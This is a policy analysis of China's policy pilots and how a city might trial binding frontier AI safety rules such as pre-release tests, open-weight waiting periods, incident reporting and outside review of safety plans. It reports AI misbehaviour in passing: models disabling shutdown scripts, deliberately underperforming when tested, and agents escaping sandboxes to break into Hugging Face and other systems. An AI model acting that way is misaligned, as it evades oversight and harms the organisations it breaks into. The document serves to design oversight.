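Suppose a pilot raised local output by 10%. If the effect shrank by the average amount, places that adopted the policy later would gain about 2.6% (10% × 0.26). A government that expected 10% everywhere might find that the policy was no longer worth its cost.

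When Wang and Yang accounted for site selection and local leaders' career incentives, the estimated shrinkage rose to 85%, which would reduce the same 10% gain to 1.5%. They suggest the central government could use this kind of information to make better forecasts.

Some of the shrinkage may come from chance rather than politics. The estimate covers only policies that became national, and the government is more likely to adopt a policy whose trial went well. Some of those trials will have gone well by chance, and that luck is unlikely to recur when the policy goes national. A ministry would therefore still see some decline even if it chose its sites by lot and discouraged any extra effort.

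After a policy was adopted nationally, counties that had not been pilot sites grew faster if they resembled the sites in income and public finances. A county one standard deviation less similar grew about 0.6 percentage points more slowly, compared with average growth of about 8%. Since most sites are rich, pilots may produce national policies that suit rich places best and widen the gap between regions.

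Wang and Yang similarly report that places gained more when their leaders had career incentives like those of leaders at the pilot sites. That result is much weaker and disappears once they allow for differences between policies, so it should carry little weight.

The 74% figure concerns economic growth and can't be applied to safety. If a testing duty led developers in Shanghai to fix 100 dangerous faults, we couldn't predict that developers in Beijing would fix 26. The number would depend on the models, the quality of the tests and how far developers cooperated. A safety rule could achieve more outside the pilot, for example if the trial had covered only careful developers with few faults to find. But the reasons the effect on growth shrank could also apply to AI. A regulator should expect some difference between a well-supported trial and ordinary enforcement, although this study doesn't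 show how large it would be.

### Nearly half the policies went no further

Wang and Yang found that 46.1% of pilots did not lead to national policies. The share was almost the same, 45.5%, among completed pilots of policies meant for the whole country. This suggests that pilots are not only for show, because if they were, the government would adopt almost everything it tried.

Pilots that had a published timetable from the start became national policies more often (62.0%) than the others (36.2%). Still, more than a third of the pilots with a timetable had not gone national by the end of the study period. A few of those were still running.

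These figures show that the government drops some policies after piloting them, but not whether it drops the right ones. To judge that, researchers would need to know how the rejected policies would have performed nationally, which is hard to find out.

The bias towards rich sites fell modestly over the four decades, and Wang and Yang think the central government may have been learning. The problem is not unique to China. They cite research by the economist Hunt Allcott that found a similar bias in the sites of American energy-saving programmes run by the company Opower. But they also cite studies that found much less bias among US states that pioneer new policies and in trials of small loans and cash payments run by two research organisations.

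The study's most important limit is that Wang and Yang do not compare pilots with having no pilots. They acknowledge this and leave the question to future work. A biased trial may still be better than none if it reveals a serious mistake before the mistake affects 1.4 billion people. The county budget reform could be an example, since adopting it nationally right away would have harmed the poorer counties all at once.

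### Fewer new pilots after 2013

Central ministries launched fewer than ten new pilots a year on average in the 1980s and 1990s. The number rose sharply from the end of the 1990s and peaked at 76 in 2013, the year after Xi Jinping became Party leader. By 2020 it had fallen by nearly half.

Wang and Yang attribute part of the fall to some ministries taking over the staff, budgets and decisions of their local offices, which had previously answered to local governments. This made the ministries more uniform, and they ran significantly fewer pilots afterwards. Local leaders also get less credit for a trial that a ministry's own staff carry out, so they have less reason to seek one.

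Research on a much larger set of policies also points to tighter central control. Before 2013, a typical central policy reached about ten cities within three years, according to SCCEI. Afterwards it reached nearly 30, while a typical local idea still spread to only about five. In fields where Xi's leadership set up central groups to take charge of policy, local experiments slowed or reversed.

Central industrial policies fitted local conditions 18% to 22% less well than local policies did, and the mismatch cost about 400 billion yuan a year in lost output. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing wanted them. But central control also helped ideas spread, because leaders competing for the same promotion are reluctant to copy each other unless Beijing orders it. The researchers estimated that the costs were more than four times the benefits.

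That calculation is about growth, and the balance could be different for AI safety. Local knowledge matters more in deciding where to build a wind farm than in deciding whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the same model poses the same danger in every province. A uniform central rule would therefore lose less local knowledge in AI safety than in industrial policy, and it would stop cities from competing for developers by offering weaker rules.

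Local regulations show a different trend. In *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, Abbey Heffer and Gunter Schubert analysed more than 3,000 regulations from ten cities and found that the share that authorised, called for or built on local experiments rose between 2010 and 2019. They describe a duty to experiment, which is backed by punishment for inaction.

The two findings can both be true because they measure different things. Wang and Yang count new pilots launched by central ministries across the country, while Heffer and Schubert measure how often ten cities mention experiments in their own rules. A city could join fewer national pilots and still describe more of its work as experimental. Some of that work may be genuine, but an official who has to experiment to avoid punishment could choose something easy and give it an ambitious name.

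### How far this undermines Heilmann's view

Wang and Yang's study is mostly consistent with Heilmann's defence of pilots as a means of discovery and persuasion. A trial in a rich city with an energetic mayor can show that a new kind of rule is possible, even if the rule would work less well elsewhere. Its good results can also persuade doubters.

Pilots can be aimed at the public as well as at officials. *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (2024) argues that earlier research focused on relations between central and local government and paid little attention to ordinary people, especially when a policy was controversial. A ministry that wants to build support can sensibly choose a site where the policy will probably succeed, but that success should not later be treated as a fair estimate of the policy's effects.

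Heilmann's account is more open to doubt on the role of central leaders, who he says protect local initiative and choose which results to spread. Wang and Yang's results on land revenue and changes of leader suggest that they choose unreliably. Their choices are probably still somewhat informative, since a windfall at one site changed the chance of adoption by only a few percentage points. But a ministry's approval is weaker evidence that a policy works than Heilmann's account suggests.

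The value of central protection is also in doubt. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* reports that the first counties to adopt reforms from below were typically politically marginal, and suggests that weak central oversight gave them room to take risks. Those counties may have benefited more from being ignored than from being protected. This is not very encouraging for AI, because the cities with leading developers are among the most closely watched in China.

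Officials would run a trial of a frontier AI rule differently under each view. Suppose developers in Shanghai found after three months that a required test for biological weapons risks gave different results each time they ran it. On Heilmann's view, the city should fix the test at once. Anyone who wanted to measure the rule's effect would object that the city was now testing a different rule. Shanghai could satisfy both by revising the test for the first six months and then keeping it unchanged for a year. Only that year's results would count as evidence for a national decision.

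## Which frontier AI safety rules could be tried

China already makes developers assess many AI models before release, but it has no binding rule aimed specifically at the severe harm a frontier model might cause. A city that wanted to try one would have to write it, defining which models it covers, what event triggers it and what evidence a developer must produce.

### Current duties mostly concern content

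China has no single comprehensive AI law, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The main binding rule for developers is the CAC's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. If a public service could influence opinion or mobilise society, its provider must pass a security assessment and file the service with the CAC. The provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable, and that its own business practices are fair (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A developer could show all this without finding out whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

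By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications or features that run on a filed model. Developers can use their local office for either procedure, so a city running a trial would already have staff who deal with developers.

The CAC still cited the 2023 measures as its authority in that notice, and a limited search found no amendment to them. But a broader regulation on internet services is under revision, and the CAC invited comments on the revised draft until 2 August 2026. According to Yicai, the draft has a new section on AI that covers labels on generated content, recommendation algorithms and the response to "relatively large" AI safety risks. Because the draft would become a State Council regulation, not a ministry rule,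 its provision on such risks could give the CAC a firmer basis for a frontier rule.

A technical standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to carry out the security assessment. It covers 31 risks, from prohibited content to unreliable service, and includes numerical thresholds. GB/T means the standard is recommended, but a developer that ignored it would probably find it harder to pass the assessment.

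The table shows the main national instruments in late 2026.

| Instrument | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Content, discrimination and users' rights |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Voluntary, but supports the binding assessment | Content, discrimination and reliability |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law (2025) | Binding law, but without specific duties for developers | AI safety and development in general |
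| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | Voluntary | Security incidents, including cyberattacks |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Binding | Ethical risks, including controllability |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Voluntary | Both content and severe harm |
| MIIT safety benchmark (in development in July 2026) | No announced duty to use it | Content, privacy and resistance to misuse |

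The Cybersecurity Law is binding, but its new AI language creates no new obligations for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The emergency guidelines come from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards. They sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and advise companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes TC260's practice guides as practical guidance rather than binding regulation.

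In July 2026, one of MIIT's research centres was still recruiting companies and experts to help build the ministry's benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Like the 2025 standard, the benchmark covers 31 risks, so it may largely be a way to test compliance with that standard. It will include "jailbreak" attacks, in which a user tries to get around a model's safeguards. Testing for these would help with frontier safety, but a model that resists a jailbreak may still have a dangerous capability that someone could reach by another method.

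Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes. They see the numerical thresholds in the 2025 standard as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards for what models can do. But regulators will find it easier to agree on a pass mark for prohibited content than on how much help with a pathogen a model may give.

### Official attention to loss of control

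In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety institute MIRI, quotes the speech in English.

The China specialist Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders share the concerns of AI safety researchers abroad. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

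Two months later, on 14 September, TC260 released its third AI safety framework under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It described the problem in more technical terms. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports that some models disabled shutdown scripts, some deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and some broke out of test environments into real systems. It also warns that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that no developer can repair every copy. It calls for research on agreed guidelines for catastrophic risks.

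The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as non-binding but a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations. The same is probably true of the new version, in which TC260 also endorses regulatory sandboxes to give new technologies room for mistakes while keeping risks controllable. Such sandboxes usually relax rules for companies, so officials would have to adapt them to test an additional requirement.

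Other evidence suggests that loss of control is still a secondary concern. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Content labels and sector-specific rules drove enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). One of that year's new binding rules, on AI companions, bans virtual partners for minors.

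In May, an expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said Beijing was open to discussing AI safety but had not settled its position. Attention has grown since then. In September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that the CAC itself had identified loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, expects Xi's speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. So far, the change has appeared in speeches and guidance but not in new binding duties for frontier developers.

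### Which developers to cover

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's regulation of AI. Four of them concern safety evidence before release, safeguards for irreversible release, incident reporting and independent verification. China's binding rules only partly cover these four areas, and a Chinese city could try one rule for each.

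All four rules could cover the same companies. For example, a city could include any company that develops or releases a model there, if the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train or matches China's leading models on a published set of tests. Regulators can check the number of calculations against computing records. Using test scores as well would cover models that reach a similar level with less computing power. Companies that only build products on someone else's model would be exempt unless they retrained it heavily.

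The city would have to update both thresholds, perhaps every six months, because a model at the frontier when the trial began might be ordinary by the end. It should publish each change in advance so that developers know whether the rule applies to them.

### Dangerous-capability tests before release

A testing rule would apply before anyone outside the company could use a covered model, whether through an app, paid access or a download. It would apply again after a major upgrade, such as substantial further training or a new ability to run code without supervision.

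To comply, a developer would run tests that the regulator had chosen in advance. The tests would measure whether the model could evade human control, carry out a serious cyberattack or help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer would send every result, including failed and repeated runs, to an outside body at least 14 days before release. If a result crossed a set danger threshold, the developer would have to add safeguards and pass a new test before releasing the model. Without this requirement, a developer could report an alarming result and still release the model 14 days later.

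The tests would also have to match how the model is released. A developer offering it as an online service could test it with its safeguards in place. A developer releasing open weights should also test a copy with the safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. Some of the tests should look like ordinary work, since some models do worse on purpose when they detect a test.

Chinese organisations have already done some of the groundwork. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework recommends measuring this partly with two sets of questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Good answers show that a model has relevant knowledge,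 but not that a beginner could use that knowledge to make a harmful agent.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, MIIT's research arm, has tried a more direct measure for cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues report that it tested 15 models that write code and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code.

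Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also pledged in December 2024 to assess models for safety before releasing them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities, but it hasn't published the results. A binding rule could therefore have more effect on who sees the test results than on whether leading companies test their models.

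### A waiting period before weights become public

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The company had trained the model to find security flaws and judged that it had become very good at exploiting them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai planned to use the delay to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, and it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

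Z.ai did this voluntarily, which shows that a developer can accept a short delay on a major release. But the company chose the length of the delay, the partners and the standard for going ahead. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

A city could turn this practice into a rule. Before publishing the weights of a covered model, a developer would have to give independent testers full access to the final version and then wait 30 days. The 30 days would start again if the developer changed the weights during that time for any reason other than to fix a problem the testers had found. The developer would also have to answer the testers' findings in writing.

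The regulator would also need the power to extend the delay if testers found a serious danger. Otherwise the rule would only postpone a dangerous model's release. To keep a cautious official from delaying a model forever, the rule could require a written reason for each extension and let the developer appeal.

Thirty days could also help defenders. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 critical or high-severity ones. Maintainers of the affected software need time to fix these flaws before attackers can download the same models. Two weeks may be enough to fix one urgent flaw, but probably not hundreds.

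A delay would fit national policy better than a ban on open weights. According to Schaefer, Xi's speech indicated that China isn't ready to abandon open-source AI despite the safety concerns.

### Incident reporting

Chinese regulations already require some incident reporting, but an incident at a frontier developer may not fit the existing categories. Suppose a model broke out of its test environment and an engineer shut it down before it reached anything important. No user would have seen prohibited content and no service would have failed, but regulators and other developers would want to know how the model got out.

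A reporting rule should therefore cover events during development as well as after release. These four would be a reasonable start:

- a model enters a computer system without permission, escapes a test environment or resists being shut down;
- someone steals the weights of an unreleased model;
- the developer finds evidence that a model gave substantial help with a weapon or a major cyberattack;
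- a model contributes to a death or serious injury.

The deadline would start when anyone at the company had good reason to believe that such an event had occurred. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will allow 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models sets deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

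A Chinese city could require developers to report incidents within 24 hours if lives were at risk and within 72 hours otherwise, with a full account after 30 days. Developers would also have to keep the relevant logs and give investigators access to them. The city could grade incidents by the four severity levels in TC260's guidelines, which would make it easier to combine its records with national ones.

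Companies will report incidents more readily if doing so does not count against them. Under the European code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A city could go further by waiving fines for companies that promptly report near misses, while keeping heavy fines for concealment.

With open weights, the rule would reach only what the developer learned from its own tests, users or the press.

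### Outside review of a developer's safety plan

The fourth rule would make developers state in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Zhang and colleagues call such a plan a "frontier safety policy" and recommend that Chinese regulators make it mandatory. The plan names the capabilities the company will test for, the level at which each becomes dangerous, and the protections it will apply at that level. California already requires large developers to publish and follow such plans, and New York's law will do the same once it takes effect.

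A covered developer would submit its plan once a year, and again before releasing a model it expected to exceed the plan's existing levels. An outside team would then have 60 days to judge whether the plan was specific enough for someone else to tell when the company had broken it, and whether the company had followed it since the last review. The team would need access to test records, staff and the models themselves, whereas the expert panels in China's ethics review have no right to use the systems they review.

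Compliance would mean submitting the plan, giving the reviewers that access, and either correcting each serious fault they found or publicly explaining why not. The plan could promise, for example, to keep a model's weights private if more than a stated share of untrained testers completed a dangerous task with its help, provided the reviewers considered that share low enough. A promise to "take appropriate measures if risks are high" would be too vague to pass.

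Besides checking that the developer respected its danger levels, the reviewers must be able to reject the levels themselves, because a developer could otherwise set them so high that it never had to act. For the same reason, the regulator should choose and pay the reviewers, as Beijing did with verifiers in the first years of its carbon market.

Outside review is also becoming more common abroad. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Some Chinese developers that sell to American customers may face similar demands, which would reduce the added cost of a review in China.

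### Do the draft AI laws provide for local trials?

Three groups of legal scholars, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University, have written model AI laws. None of these drafts has legal force. The Nanjing group released its draft on 9 April 2026. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), it is 13 pages long, compared with around 30 for each of the other two, and leaves most details to later regulations.

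The Nanjing draft would ban some uses of AI, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and treat others as high-risk. AI would count as high-risk if it could spread content widely, make automated decisions or mobilise society in ways that might trigger systemic risk. This definition could cover a frontier model, but it does not mention help with weapons or loss of control.

Concordia AI's account mentions no special AI zones or local trials in any of the three drafts. The account is brief, so the drafts may still contain such a provision, especially the two longer ones. A clause on special zones would give local officials political cover and perhaps a legal basis for a trial. Shenzhen and Shanghai could still act without one, because they already have broad legislative powers.

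The legal scholar Xu Lei supports experiments more directly. In *Experimentalist Governance*, Xu proposes a system for governing AI in which the government coordinates, companies lead, researchers provide support and the public takes part, with rules that change as evidence accumulates. Xu also recommends exemptions from liability, which make sense for a company trying a new product in good faith. In a trial of a safety duty, an exemption would have to exclude companies that hid test results, because otherwise companies would have much less reason to comply.

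### The case for a national rule from the start

A local rule can't protect a region from models released elsewhere. If Shanghai delayed the release of a dangerous model but a developer in Hangzhou published a similar one, people in Shanghai would be no safer. Developers might also move to avoid the rule, and a two-year trial would leave most of the country uncovered while several new generations of models appeared. For a rule meant to prevent catastrophe, that delay could be more dangerous than starting with an imperfect national rule.

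A national rule doesn't have to wait for an AI law. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were not ripe for a unified law and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. But the CAC's 2023 measures applied nationwide from the start, even though they were labelled interim. If regulators had the legal basis, they could introduce a frontier rule the same way and revise it after a year, so the practical choice is between a local trial and a provisional national rule.

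Incident reporting has the strongest case for starting nationally. Reporting is a small burden when nothing has gone wrong, serious incidents are rare, and a warning from one developer is useful to all the others. The waiting period would also work better nationally, because a local one would put a city's developers at a disadvantage while developers elsewhere could still post similar weights online.

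A local trial would be more useful for rules on testing and outside review. Nobody yet knows which tests Chinese regulators could run reliably, how many qualified reviewers they could find or how much access developers would grant. Shanghai could work this out with a handful of companies before the CAC imposed the same procedure on every frontier developer in the country.

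## What a regional trial of a frontier AI rule could measure

A trial with a handful of companies can show whether a testing procedure works, but not whether it prevents severe harm. China has about ten leading developers of frontier models, and serious incidents are probably rare at each of them. A two-year trial would therefore almost certainly not produce clear evidence that a rule had made such incidents less common. It could show how much the rule costs, whether developers report honestly and how quickly they respond when something goes wrong.

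### About ten developers in four cities

China publishes no official list of frontier developers. The table gives ten companies that most lists would include, arranged by headquarters city, with their best-known models in brackets.

| City | Developers | Who could pass a binding local rule |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | ByteDance (Doubao), Baidu (Ernie), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) | Beijing's legislature, by ordinary local regulation |
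| Hangzhou | Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek | Zhejiang's provincial legislature |
| Shanghai | MiniMax, StepFun | Shanghai's legislature, for the whole city or for Pudong |
| Shenzhen | Tencent (Hunyuan), Huawei (Pangu) | Shenzhen's legislature, under its special-zone powers |

Shenzhen and Pudong, the places with the widest legal powers, don't have the most prominent open-weight developers. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a California legislative hearing, quotes a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory scientist who said that four of the world's five leading open-weight models were Chinese. The four were DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen, whose developers are all in Beijing or Hangzhou. A trial in Shenzhen or Pudong would cover these companies only if the rule also applied to their local offices.

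A looser definition of a frontier developer would add only a few companies. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen companies made the 2024 safety pledge and five others signed an updated version in July 2025. Even if all 22 counted as frontier developers, an evenly split trial would have only 11 on each side.

### Effects that cross regional borders

An AI model's users can be anywhere, so the harm it causes often falls outside the region that regulates its developer. Reuters linked California-based OpenAI to AI agents that hijacked a German website, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A trial that counted harm by location would record that incident in Germany and make California look safer. Researchers should therefore count incidents by developer, wherever the victims are.

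Counting by developer doesn't remove every spillover. A Shenzhen company might build its product on Qwen, which is developed in Hangzhou, and inherit a flaw that makes Shenzhen's rule look worse than it is. A Hangzhou developer might also copy Shenzhen's tests because they are useful, which would be good for safety but would shrink the difference the trial is meant to measure.

Companies can also leave the region. To make this harder, a proposed measure on the California Attorney General's website would base coverage on where the work happens. Among other conditions, a company would need to have its main frontier research site in California or at least 100 people there who work mainly on frontier AI. A company with its main site elsewhere and 110 such people in California could still fall below the threshold by moving 11 of them to another state.

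Researchers can limit how much companies distort the comparison by moving if they fix the list of companies before the city announces the rule and keep each company in its original group even if it later moves. Medical researchers do the same with patients who stop taking a drug. The result would include the effect of companies escaping the rule, which the government needs to know about.

The remaining obstacle is that a region with a stricter rule bears the whole burden of a test that benefits everyone. Most zones have tried looser rules, which attract companies. Europe's AI sandboxes show how hard it can be to attract volunteers even to a scheme meant to help them. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, suggests that companies may stay away because they worry about confidentiality and because a sandbox can neither relax the rules nor guarantee that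 a product complies with them. She also warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies choose the national sandbox that suits them best. A city that asked companies to accept an extra duty, without offering help, would find few volunteers, and those would probably be the most careful developers.

The central government could pay for the tests and the computing power they need, without adding general subsidies that would blur the result.

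### Why eight developers could not show fewer serious incidents

Suppose four developers work under a new rule for two years while four others work without it, so each group has eight developer-years. Suppose also that developers without the rule each average one serious incident every four years, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, and that the rule halves this rate.

The chance that the trial would detect this improvement follows in three steps:

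1. The developers outside can expect 8 × 0.25 = 2 incidents in total, and those inside 8 × 0.125 = 1.
2. Researchers commonly accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If the rule did nothing, each incident would be equally likely to happen on either side. Four incidents outside and none inside would then have a probability of (½)⁴, or 6.3%, which is too high. Five outside and none inside would have a probability of (½)⁵, or 3.1%, which passes. If there were one incident inside, there would have to be at least seven outside.
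3. If incidents happen independently, the Poisson distribution gives their probabilities. When one incident is expected, there is a 36.8% chance of none. When two are expected, there is a 5.3% chance of five or more. The chance of both is 0.368 × 0.053, or 1.9%. The other results that pass, such as one incident against seven, add about 0.2 percentage points.

The trial's statistical power is therefore about 2%. Even though the rule halves the incident rate, about 98 trials in 100 would fail to show it. In roughly 18 of them, the developers under the rule would have more incidents than the others.

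Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. If the rule halves the rate, a third of all incidents will happen inside the zone instead of half. The standard formula for the number of incidents needed to distinguish a third from a half is [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.471) ÷ (0.5 − 0.333)]², which comes to about 54. The 1.645 represents the 5% threshold and the 0.842 represents the 80% power, while 0.5 and 0.471 are the standard deviations for a single incident if the rule has no effect and if it halves the rate, respectively.

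One developer-year on each side produces 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 incidents, so the trial needs about 54 ÷ 0.375 = 144 developer-years on each side. The exact test used above is a little stricter and raises this to roughly 150. With four developers on each side, that would take almost 40 years.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that all developers start with the same risk and that one incident doesn't make another more likely. Catastrophes would also be far rarer than one per developer every four years.

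Counting near misses as well would help. If developers outside the zone had three such events a year and the rule halved that rate, a two-year trial with the same eight developers would have about a 60% chance of detecting the effect. But the comparison would be fair only if developers inside and outside the zone had to report in the same way. If only those under the rule had to report near misses, they could look more dangerous because they disclosed more.

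### Outcomes common enough to count

A trial would be more informative if it used proxy measures, which are frequent, measurable outcomes that stand in for a rare one. The table matches some of these measures to the four candidate rules.

| Rule | What a trial could measure | When the measure misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Agreement with independent repeats, flaws found before release, cost and delay | Both teams use the same weak test, or a careful developer finds more flaws |
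| Waiting period for open weights | Flaws that outside testers report, the share fixed before publication, length of delay | Testers have too little time or access to find anything |
| Incident reporting | Share of known incidents reported, speed of response to staged ones | The definition leaves out important incidents |
| Outside review of safety plans | Share of changes disclosed, share of reviewers' findings corrected | The plan is too vague for anyone to break |

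Cost and delay are the easiest effects to measure, yet regulators often know little about them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) discusses what companies should report about models that only their own staff use, but leaves it to later research to estimate how much time, staff and money this reporting would take. A trial could fill that gap by having developers record the hours and computing power they use to comply, though a low cost would be good news only if the tests were thorough. Developers should also give the regulator a planned release date before testing begins, because otherwise they could blame the rule for a delay that had another cause.

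Independent repeats are the best check on a developer's own test results, but they depend on what the outside team may see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three resources: access to a model's inner workings, the number of questions the auditor could ask, and the auditor's computing power. They tried this on three tasks:

- To estimate how differently 1,650 small models treated two groups of people, more questions and computing power helped more than deeper access.
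- To detect when a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question, deeper access was decisive. This test used 1,500 small models.
- To detect lies by four large language models, a first look at the models' internal activity was crucial, but looking deeper added little.

An outside team that can only send questions to a model might reproduce a developer's score and still miss a swapped answer. These experiments used small models, so they can't show how much access a test for biological weapons risks would need, but they suggest that a trial should set evaluators' access separately for each kind of test.

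Access can be very limited. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that they could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. A trial shouldn't count such a visit as a full independent repeat.

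The number of flaws a developer finds before release is harder to interpret, because a high count could mean that the model is dangerous or that the developer searched well. To distinguish the two, the regulator could give every developer the same open model with ten hidden faults and count how many each team found. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary online access did not.

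A trial could also measure whether test findings change what developers do. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026). The trial could count pauses like this, along with added safeguards and cancelled releases. If tests never changed a decision over two years, the regulator should ask whether the danger thresholds were too high.

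The share of flaws fixed is a better measure of what the waiting period achieves than the number found. An Anthropic manager told the California hearing that about 50 organisations had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the first month of the company's Glasswing programme. She said the hard part was now fixing flaws fast enough rather than finding them. If testers found 500 flaws with a new open model and software maintainers had fixed only 50 by publication day, the 30-day wait would have done much less good than a reader might assume from the number found.

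### How complete a report is

Regulators can easily count the documents that companies file, but they learn little about the documents' content from the count. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines a separate California law that requires developers to describe their training data. The major developers published documents, but OpenAI's was short and included general statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Regulators who measured compliance by publication alone would count OpenAI as compliant.

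*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers a better measure for safety plans. It traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of AI developers' published plans and checked whether each company's own summary identified the important changes. The summaries missed 64% of them under a strict standard and 30% under a lenient one, which accepted a mention of the general type of commitment. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, the summaries missed 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

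A language model did the first round of coding and only one person checked it, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. The method would still suit a trial of the outside review rule. A city that required a marked-up copy of every revised plan would hardly need the measure. All five important changes were visible in the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced in full.

The completeness of incident reports is harder to measure, because nobody knows the true number of incidents. The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test logs, and it found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. If each case had appeared in one log, an inspector who read 1,000 logs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Evaluators would have to search all the logs with software and then read the suspicious ones.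 They could then compare their findings with the developer's reports.

### Staged incidents

A regulator could stage incidents to learn how developers respond, rather than wait for real ones. For example, it could have an agent in a test environment try to contact an outside server that the regulator controls. Evaluators would record how long the developer took to notice, stop the agent and send a report.

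A real incident shows why these times are worth measuring. Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists the times from breach to detection and from detection to control among the main facts a regulator should ask for.

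Suppose evaluators staged ten incidents at each of the eight developers over two years. If developers outside the pilot zone reported half of them on time and those inside reported 80%, the trial would have a power of more than 80%, compared with only 2% when the outcome was serious incidents at the same eight companies. The higher figure assumes that the ten results from each company are independent, which they would not fully be, because a company with a poor alarm system would fail repeatedly. The staged incidents would also mislead if staff knew when to expect them, or if they were much easier to spot than a real escape.

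### California's first year

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is almost a year old and is the closest foreign equivalent to a regional trial. Brookings calls the state "the test bed for frontier model governance" in the absence of federal action. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that a rule made too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting for evidence may leave people unprotected. It describes the law as a way out of this dilemma because the law is meant to produce that evidence.

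The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Davis Polk, only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety plan, and they must also disclose risk assessments before release and normally send the office a summary of them every three months.

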